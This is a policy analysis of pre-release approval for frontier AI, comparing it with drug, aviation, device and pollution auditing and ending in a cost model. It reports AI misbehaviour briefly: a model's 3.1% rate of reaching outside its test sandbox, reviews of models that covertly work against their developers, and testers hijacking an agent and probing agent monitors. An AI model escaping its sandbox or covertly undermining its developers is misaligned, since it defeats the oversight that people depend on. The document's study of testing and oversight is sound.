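
A drug is a particular molecule, so a report that it harmed one patient is evidence about its effects on others. Frontier models are harder to define. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different filters, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. This problem looks solvable, because a law can define what it approves, such as a named model with particular safeguards, tools and users. Drug law also had to define what counts as a new drug.

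Measuring the risks is much harder. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, have standard ways to detect the damage, and can estimate from large trials how often it happens. Nobody has comparable indicators for a catastrophe caused by AI, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle. They compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, to regulators' stress tests of banks. The stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, because testers tend to examine disasters they have already imagined. Developers now publish misbehaviour rates from thousands of scenarios, but nobody knows how to convert a figure such as Mythos 5.2's 3.1% rate of reaching outside its sandbox into a probability of catastrophe.

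The FDA knows which drug trials are under way because a company must register an experimental drug before giving it to people, whereas an AI developer can run a thousand tests without anyone outside the company knowing. Even invited investigators can have trouble getting the records. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

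Limits on American developers can be enforced because only a few companies train frontier models, and Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. Foreign models are harder to limit. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some tasks, though Moonshot said it trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that US officials had considered several ways to restrict Chinese models but dropped them because they feared stifling innovation.

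The FDA didn't start with all these advantages either. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but review before sale began only in the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter AI rules could likewise build the knowledge that approval needs. They also warn that the most severe risks might materialise before regulators have learned how to prevent them.

### Staff, money and computing power

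CAISI's budget of about $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, thinks the agency will eventually need closer to $100 million. METR, a private nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

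Computing power alone could use up much of CAISI's budget. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Renting that much computing power at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour would cost CAISI $1.4 million to $2.1 million, or around a tenth of its annual budget, for one kind of test on one model. A developer could lend the computing power, but the approver would then need the developer's cooperation to run tests the developer might dislike.

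Small teams, and even one skilled person with good access, can still find important flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and broke through OpenAI's protections in about half of their attempts. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

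Transformer points out that the recent system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the better-funded UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so the cards aren't enough to judge which institute is better at finding vulnerabilities.

An approver also needs enough people to read what it receives. METR and Redwood had so much material on the Hugging Face breach that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes investigator Ryan Greenblatt as writing that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. If an approver used the developer's own models for this work, it could also miss whatever those models tend to miss.

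Hiring is difficult because the people who can test frontier models earn far more at the companies that build them. CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In November CAISI still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

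An approver must also protect what developers give it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A body that held unreleased frontier models would be a much more attractive target.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An approver can have money, experience and full veto power and still not understand what it is approving. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

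The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some of the FAA officials responsible for judging the aircraft didn't know. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification plans were adequate.

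Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic. The US House transportation committee found in 2020 that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known about this result but had not reported it to the agency. The FAA therefore approved the aircraft without this evidence.

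Better information didn't guarantee that the FAA would act either. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened about three months after the analysis.

An approver does not have to do all the work itself. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines had achieved an excellent safety record while the FAA delegated this work. An AI approver will have to rely on the developer's engineers for many facts, because nobody else knows how the model was trained. But it needs enough experts of its own to recognise when a change matters, and the developer's staff need to be legally required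 to report results like the one from Boeing's simulator.

### What a reviewer can conclude from its access

The four-level audit scale of Brundage and colleagues, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), links an auditor's access to the confidence its findings deserve.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Conclusions about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline |
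| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgment about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and a fuller range of systems and internal processes | Greater confidence about the whole company, but no guarantee against serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to test the company's whole account | A finding that the company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

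An approver working at AAL-1 could reasonably certify that a particular version behaved well in particular tests. That approval would mislead the public if they took it to mean that the company was safe.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears to go beyond AAL-1. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's six staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR keeps the work of these six staff separate from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic. OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on November 16, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

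| Reviewer | Subject and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams; excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No company veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; four months | Selected models, training data and records; employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
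| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

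METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a problem from one part of the company to another, while the reviewers at OpenAI work within subjects agreed beforehand. An approving body limited in this way could miss a danger that lies between those subjects. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, will at least cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

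Contact with employees is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of review.

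Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours, but an employee who knew about a problem like the one in Boeing's simulator might find it hard to get the information out. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a dispute with OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing it, but the published terms support much of what these critics say about scope.

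OpenAI's terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post about the results. Anthropic's arrangements also vary. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is on Anthropic's lowest tier and needs permission to publish.

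An approver with legal powers would need publication rights less than a reviewer without them, but it would need wide access more, because it would be accountable for the whole decision.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 government bank examiners in the United States in 2022. That averages about six for each of the roughly 9,600 insured banks and credit unions, the same number METR has at Anthropic, but large banks get far more. Bank examiners also have a legal right to the records they want and receive hundreds of standard measurements from every bank each quarter.

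### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A field experiment in India gives the best evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan put a randomly chosen half, approximately, of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers assigned the auditors randomly, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and independent technicians remeasured the pollution at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

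Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

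The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change would have achieved alone. Technicians could also return to the same chimney and measure the true level of pollution, an advantage that AI regulators lack. An AI regulator could rerun an auditor's tests and discover false reporting, but if the tests missed a danger, the rerun would miss it too. Planting known flaws in models to see whether auditors find them would come closer to the checks in Gujarat.

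Random assignment would also be difficult with so few qualified evaluators. According to Reuters, AI companies have discussed protecting trade secrets by barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. This would shrink the pool further. But a regulator could still choose the evaluator, even from a short list, and pay it from a common fund.

An auditor can also fail because the company controls what it sees. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared. European law required outside certification, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to provide it. TÜV's inspectors visited the factory repeatedly from 1997 onwards, but they announced their visits, and employees hid the evidence beforehand. French health inspectors exposed the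 fraud in 2010, by which time about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that medical device certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on signs of a problem. Purchase records could have shown that PIP, a breast implant maker, was buying too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it sold. European rules now require surprise inspections. An AI approver could similarly check a developer's computing logs against the training runs and tests it had declared.

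Removing the developer's fee wouldn't make a reviewer fully independent. METR and Redwood told Reuters that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed from the Hugging Face report. But they also said that the risk of the report deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted it. A legal right of access would largely remove that worry, whether or not reviewers could also veto deployments.

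Many of the people qualified to review frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, or may want to in future. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI, once led OpenAI's alignment work. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave an approver with few people who understand the models. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. These rules would help with financial conflicts of interest, but would do less about assumptions people picked up in their old jobs.

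A government reviewer may be independent of developers and still depend on politicians. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials behind the halt to CAISI's public assessments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

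CAISI's technical work seems to have had little influence on the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI apparently tested the model days before the order, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If the same people could overrule an approval agency, a developer's political connections might matter more than its test results.

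### Government, private or mixed review

The strongest argument for a government agency is that it can compel a developer to cooperate, so its access doesn't depend on being invited back. It can also use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. The UK institute's results show that a government can attract excellent testers if it pays for them. But an agency also serves the government's aims, as the Chinese regulator's focus on political content shows. To resist pressure over individual models, it would need leaders with fixed terms, a budget that doesn't depend on White House approval, and a duty to record its reasons.

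Private auditors can offer higher salaries and grow faster than a government agency, and no president can dismiss them. Several auditors with different methods may catch dangers that a single agency would miss. Their main weakness is the commercial pressure to be lenient when companies can choose their auditor. A nonprofit funded by donations avoids that pressure, but it still can't inspect a company that refuses access.

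A mixed system could use private testers while the government keeps the power to compel and refuse. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Hassabis's proposed standards body could play a similar role if it were independent of the companies it judged.

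But mixed systems have also failed badly. The FAA delegated work to Boeing's employees, European governments left PIP's certification to a private company, and Gujarat's old rules combined a state regulator with private auditors. In each case the public authority checked too little of the work itself. The experiment in Gujarat kept private auditors but made their reports much more honest by changing who selected them, who paid them and who repeated their measurements.

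The most promising design for frontier AI would therefore have the agency assign private evaluators, pay them from a common fund, repeat some of their tests and make the final decision itself. Funding is a small obstacle compared with the shortage of experts. If five companies each spent just enough on AI to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion over three years, they would together spend about $17 billion a year. A 0.6% levy on that spending would raise the $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs.

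## What delay costs and when approval is worth it

Delays and mistaken rejections would probably be bigger drawbacks of an approval rule than the approver's budget. While a finished model waits for approval, people go without any benefits it would bring, and they lose more if the approver wrongly blocks it. Nobody has measured these losses for frontier AI, but economists have studied the equivalent for medicines since the 1970s.

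### What people lose while a model waits

While a new model is delayed, users lose whatever it would do better than the best model they can already use. Over a month, that loss is small if the new model only writes slightly better emails than the old one. It is much larger if the new model finds software flaws that the old one misses, as Mozilla's engineer reported of Mythos 5.2. During a month's wait, those flaws would stay in Firefox, where attackers could find them. This loss falls on society, because the repairs protect everyone who uses the browser.

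A delay can also keep a worse-behaved model in use. Mythos 5.2 reached outside Anthropic's test sandbox much less often than Mythos 5. If that drop reflects better behaviour, delaying Mythos 5.2 by a month would have left partners using the riskier model for that month.

The revenue lost to a delay falls mainly on the developer. Suppose a month's delay prevents a new model from earning $500 million, and customers spend $450 million of that on rival models instead. The developer loses the full $500 million, but most of the money goes to other companies, and customers still get a model to use. An estimate of society's loss that added the lost revenue to the model's full value to its users would also count the price twice, because that value already includes what they would have paid.

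The developer may also lose ground to competitors. A rule that covers every American developer wouldn't put any of them far behind the others, but Castro points out that foreign companies would face fewer constraints. If customers switch to a foreign model, the developer loses business, and the public is also worse off if that model has weaker safeguards or a hostile government gains from the switch. Castro also warns that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, but much of that review happens while the manufacturer is still designing and testing, so a finished aircraft waits for only part of that time.

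Delay can improve safety if others use the time to prepare. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, those partners could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. The June suspension of Mythos 5 took the model away from defenders as well, so they benefited much less from those weeks. Defenders also lose their head start when a developer not covered by the approval rule releases a model with the same abilities.

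### What a stricter drug law cost

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new medicine was safe, but it could start selling if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. In 1962, Congress removed the time limit, so a company couldn't sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. Congress also required proof that the drug worked and gave the FDA control over testing in people.

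Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. The model assumed that companies introduce more drugs when demand for medicines and doctors' services has been growing. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies actually introduced, and he attributed the whole gap to the law.

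Having fewer drugs is a loss only if the missing ones would have been useful. Peltzman concluded that the law had prevented little waste on useless drugs. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing such drugs, sales would have dropped as the doctors learned better, but sales held up. Hospitals, whose buyers should be harder to fool, bought relatively little of the pre-1962 drugs in the first year but had roughly caught up with other customers by the fourth.

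Peltzman then estimated consumer surplus, the amount by which a drug's value to buyers exceeds its price. The lifetime surplus from one year's new drugs fell from $491 million to about $82 million, a net loss of roughly $400 million a year, or $330 million if a drug's benefits last only 15 years. He compared the loss to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

Grabowski and his co-authors objected that Peltzman's model included only demand, so anything else that changed after 1962 would look like an effect of the law. Researchers may have already found the easiest drugs to discover, and the FDA's commissioner noted that approvals were also falling in England, France and Germany. Better science had made safety tests more expensive. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, and the economist Stanley Lebergott argued that this fear alone would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs, even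 if the FDA had done nothing.

Peltzman had some evidence that worldwide causes did not explain the whole decline. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Something specific to the United States probably caused part of the decline, and the law is the obvious candidate, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

The paperwork figures Seidman gives in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* fit both views. One company's drug applications grew from 27 pages in 1938 to 430 in 1958, 12,370 in 1962 and about 72,000 in 1968. The drugs differed, but the burden was evidently growing before the new rules could have had much effect.

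Peltzman's article left out drug safety, which he covered in a longer study. That study compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. Seidman calls this comparison highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters would happen with or without the law. An AI approver would exist mainly to prevent disasters, so the $400 million figure leaves out the most important part of the calculation. The figure also measures the cost of making an existing approver stricter, since drugs already needed approval before 1962.

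Peltzman's work is still a useful warning about where approval may do harm. If he is right about even half of the decline in new drugs, the largest loss came from drugs that companies never introduced.

### How strict an approver should be

An approver that makes fewer wrong approvals will usually make more wrong refusals. The usual standard for drug trials allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be to minimise the total expected harm from both kinds of error, in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* They based the harm from each error on data about how much harm each disease does.

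For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax. An earlier version of the paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), explains the difference. Dying patients with no treatment lose little by trying a useless drug but a great deal by missing one that works. A drug that more people will take should also have a larger trial.

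The same reasoning counts against a single standard for every AI deployment. An approver could accept weaker evidence for a limited release to people defending hospital networks than for publishing a model's weights. But users' eagerness for a new model is a weaker reason for leniency than patients' eagerness for a new drug. A dying patient who takes an experimental drug mostly risks their own health. A frontier model's users get its benefits, but a cyberattack carried out or a disease engineered with its help would harm people who never used it.

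### What deadlines do to a review

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for committing to review deadlines. The agency eventually promised to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline, compared with 3% of other drugs, were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

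The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures in July. The new rates were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. Because these counts are small, a few mistakes can change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA's records had missed many more.

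Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell sharply after the deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

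The link between review deadlines and drug safety is disputed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the question in *Time Enough for Safety*, using corrected data and additional explanatory factors, and found the relationship neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had already defended the agency in 2008, but that doesn't make the reanalysis wrong. Reviewers may also spend longest on drugs with the hardest safety questions, which would make approvals near the deadline look worse even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues themselves note that deadlines could do more good than harm if they speed up decisions enough.

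This evidence shows that reviewers time their decisions to meet deadlines, so a law that sets one should also fund enough staff to meet it without cutting reviews short. The evidence is too weak to show that deadlines make drugs dangerous. OpenAI proposed a similar deadline for AI in June 2026. Under its plan, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to keep up.

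### How long AI developers can wait

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days |
| OpenAI's pause in some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days |
| US government's voluntary review | Up to 30 days |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus models | 3 weeks to more than 9 |
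| Average gap between Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | About 2.5 months |
| FDA's goal for a standard new drug | 10 months |

A 30-day review would take up about two-fifths of the gap between recent Mythos models. The company could work on its next model during the review, so it needn't release fewer models, but each one would reach the public a month later. A ten-month review would have kept Mythos 5 off the market until April 2027, long after Anthropic had built better models.

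OpenAI's own pauses totaled about 25 days. Axios reported the first on August 18. The second began on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses show that a leading developer can lose a few weeks and stay competitive, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. But they are an imperfect guide to the burden of approval. OpenAI stopped some of its research because it knew of specific problems, and its existing products stayed on sale. An approval rule would delay every model it covered, including those with nothing wrong.

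The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra better shows how much a block harms users. Its successor came out in November, so they probably waited only a month or two for a comparable model. A wrongly blocked drug may have no replacement for years. Wrongly blocking an AI model could therefore do much less harm, unless the approver mistakenly objected to the next model for the same reason.

### A break-even rule

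Let p be the share of models entering review that are dangerous, counted before the company screens any out. Let H be the average harm if a dangerous model is released, and d the fall in the share of dangerous models that get through when an approver is added. Approval then prevents an average of p·H·d in harm per model. If C is the average cost per model of delay and false blocks, approval is worth having when:

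p·H·d > C

In the earlier two-reviewer example, adding the approver cuts the share of dangerous models that get through from 20% to 6% if the reviewers' mistakes are independent (d = 0.14), or to about 15% if their correlation is 0.5 (d = 0.048). With p = 5% and C = $200 million, H must exceed about $29 billion in the first case and $83 billion in the second for approval to be worth it. If a life is valued at $10 million, these amounts are equivalent to about 2,900 and 8,300 deaths.

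All of these inputs are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

| Assumptions | Break-even harm if d = 0.14 | Break-even harm if d = 0.048 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, C = $200 million | $29 billion | $83 billion |
| p = 1%, C = $200 million | $143 billion | $417 billion |
| p = 20%, C = $200 million | $7 billion | $21 billion |
| p = 5%, C = $50 million | $7 billion | $21 billion |
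| p = 5%, C = $2 billion | $286 billion | $833 billion |

Halving p or d doubles the break-even harm, and halving C halves it. The FRONTIER Act counts an incident with more than $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. If the average dangerous model did only $1 billion in harm, approval would be worth at most $7 million per model at p = 5%, even with independent reviewers, so the case for approval depends on much larger disasters.

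H is also an average, and most dangerous models might do little damage. If one in a thousand caused a $30 trillion catastrophe and the rest caused nothing, H would be $30 billion, just enough to justify approval in the more favourable case. If only one in ten thousand did, H would be $3 billion, far too little even in that case. Nobody can currently tell these two possibilities apart, so people who agree about everything else can reasonably disagree about whether approval is worth it.

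The cost C depends heavily on false blocks. At p = 5%, 50 of every 1,000 models entering review would be dangerous. If the two reviews made independent errors, at the false-block rates used earlier, the approver would stop seven dangerous models the company had passed and about 90 safe ones. If the wait cost $100 million per model and each false block cost $1 billion, C would be $190 million per model, nearly half of it from false blocks. An approver that mostly sent models back for quick repairs would cost much less than one that rejected them outright.

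The rule can also overstate the veto's value, because it counts everything the approver finds as a benefit of the veto. If mandatory testing without a veto would already lead developers to fix 90% of the dangers that an approver would stop, the veto itself would contribute a d of only 0.014. It would also add less cost, because the testing takes time either way. If the veto added $50 million per model, H would have to exceed about $71 billion to justify it, even with independent reviewers.

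The result could also change in either direction depending on how the developer responds to external approval. If the prospect of refusal led it to halve its own misses, the break-even harm at a correlation of 0.5 would fall from $83 billion to about $40 billion. If it instead relaxed its own checks enough to cancel the benefit of approval, approval would not be worth its cost at any value of H.

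The formula leaves out what an approver learns over time. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA improved knowledge of medicines by requiring companies to do research before selling them. It also argues that approval before market entry is potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate, because companies have the strongest reason to comply when they need permission. Better evidence about one model could help an approver judge the next, so the formula might undervalue early reviews.

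### Ways to reduce the cost

A threshold can limit mandatory approval to the models most likely to be dangerous. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and a capability test selects five for approval. If the dangerous one is among them 80% of the time, p rises from 5% to 16% among the models reviewed. The break-even harm falls from $29 billion to about $9 billion, and the total cost falls by three-quarters. However, one dangerous model in five gets only internal review.

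Thresholds also affect competition. Khan notes that evaluation and audit requirements could add an entry cost for a startup that reaches the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays. A month's wait would hurt a company with one model and little cash more than it would hurt Google. If a common fund paid for reviews, startups would avoid the fee but would still have to wait.

A deadline limits the cost of delay, but it helps only if it cuts C by a larger proportion than it cuts d. If a shorter review reduced C from $200 million to $120 million but halved d from 0.14 to 0.07, the break-even harm would rise from $29 billion to $34 billion. An approver could avoid some of this increase by extending the deadline, with a stated reason, for models in which it had found a specific problem and letting the others deploy on time.

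Staged release reduces the losses from delay by giving some people the model while the review continues. Security teams could get it first, since they lose most from a delay and can use the time to prepare. A developer can do this voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or a law could require approval only for the wider stages. Early users also produce evidence that artificial tests can't.

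That evidence can't rule out rare incidents. If 100 partners each ran 1,000 tasks without a serious incident, the approver could be 95% confident that such incidents happened less than about three times per 100,000 tasks. At 100 million tasks a day after general release, that would still allow up to about 3,000 incidents a day. Partners may also use the model more carefully than the public would.

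Reviewing a model during training would save time without exposing outside users to it. The approver could run most of its tests on a late checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and then check what changed by the end of training. If 20 days of a 30-day review took place before training finished, the review would delay the launch by only 10 days. In the example where delay costs $100 million, the total cost would fall from $190 million to about $123 million per model.

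An approver involved during training might also influence the response to problems like the one that led to OpenAI's September pause, which a review at public release would reach too late. Since 1962, the FDA has had a similar power to stop or change a drug trial before the company applies to sell the drug. But an AI model can change substantially in the last stage of training, so the approver would still need to test the final version before approving it.
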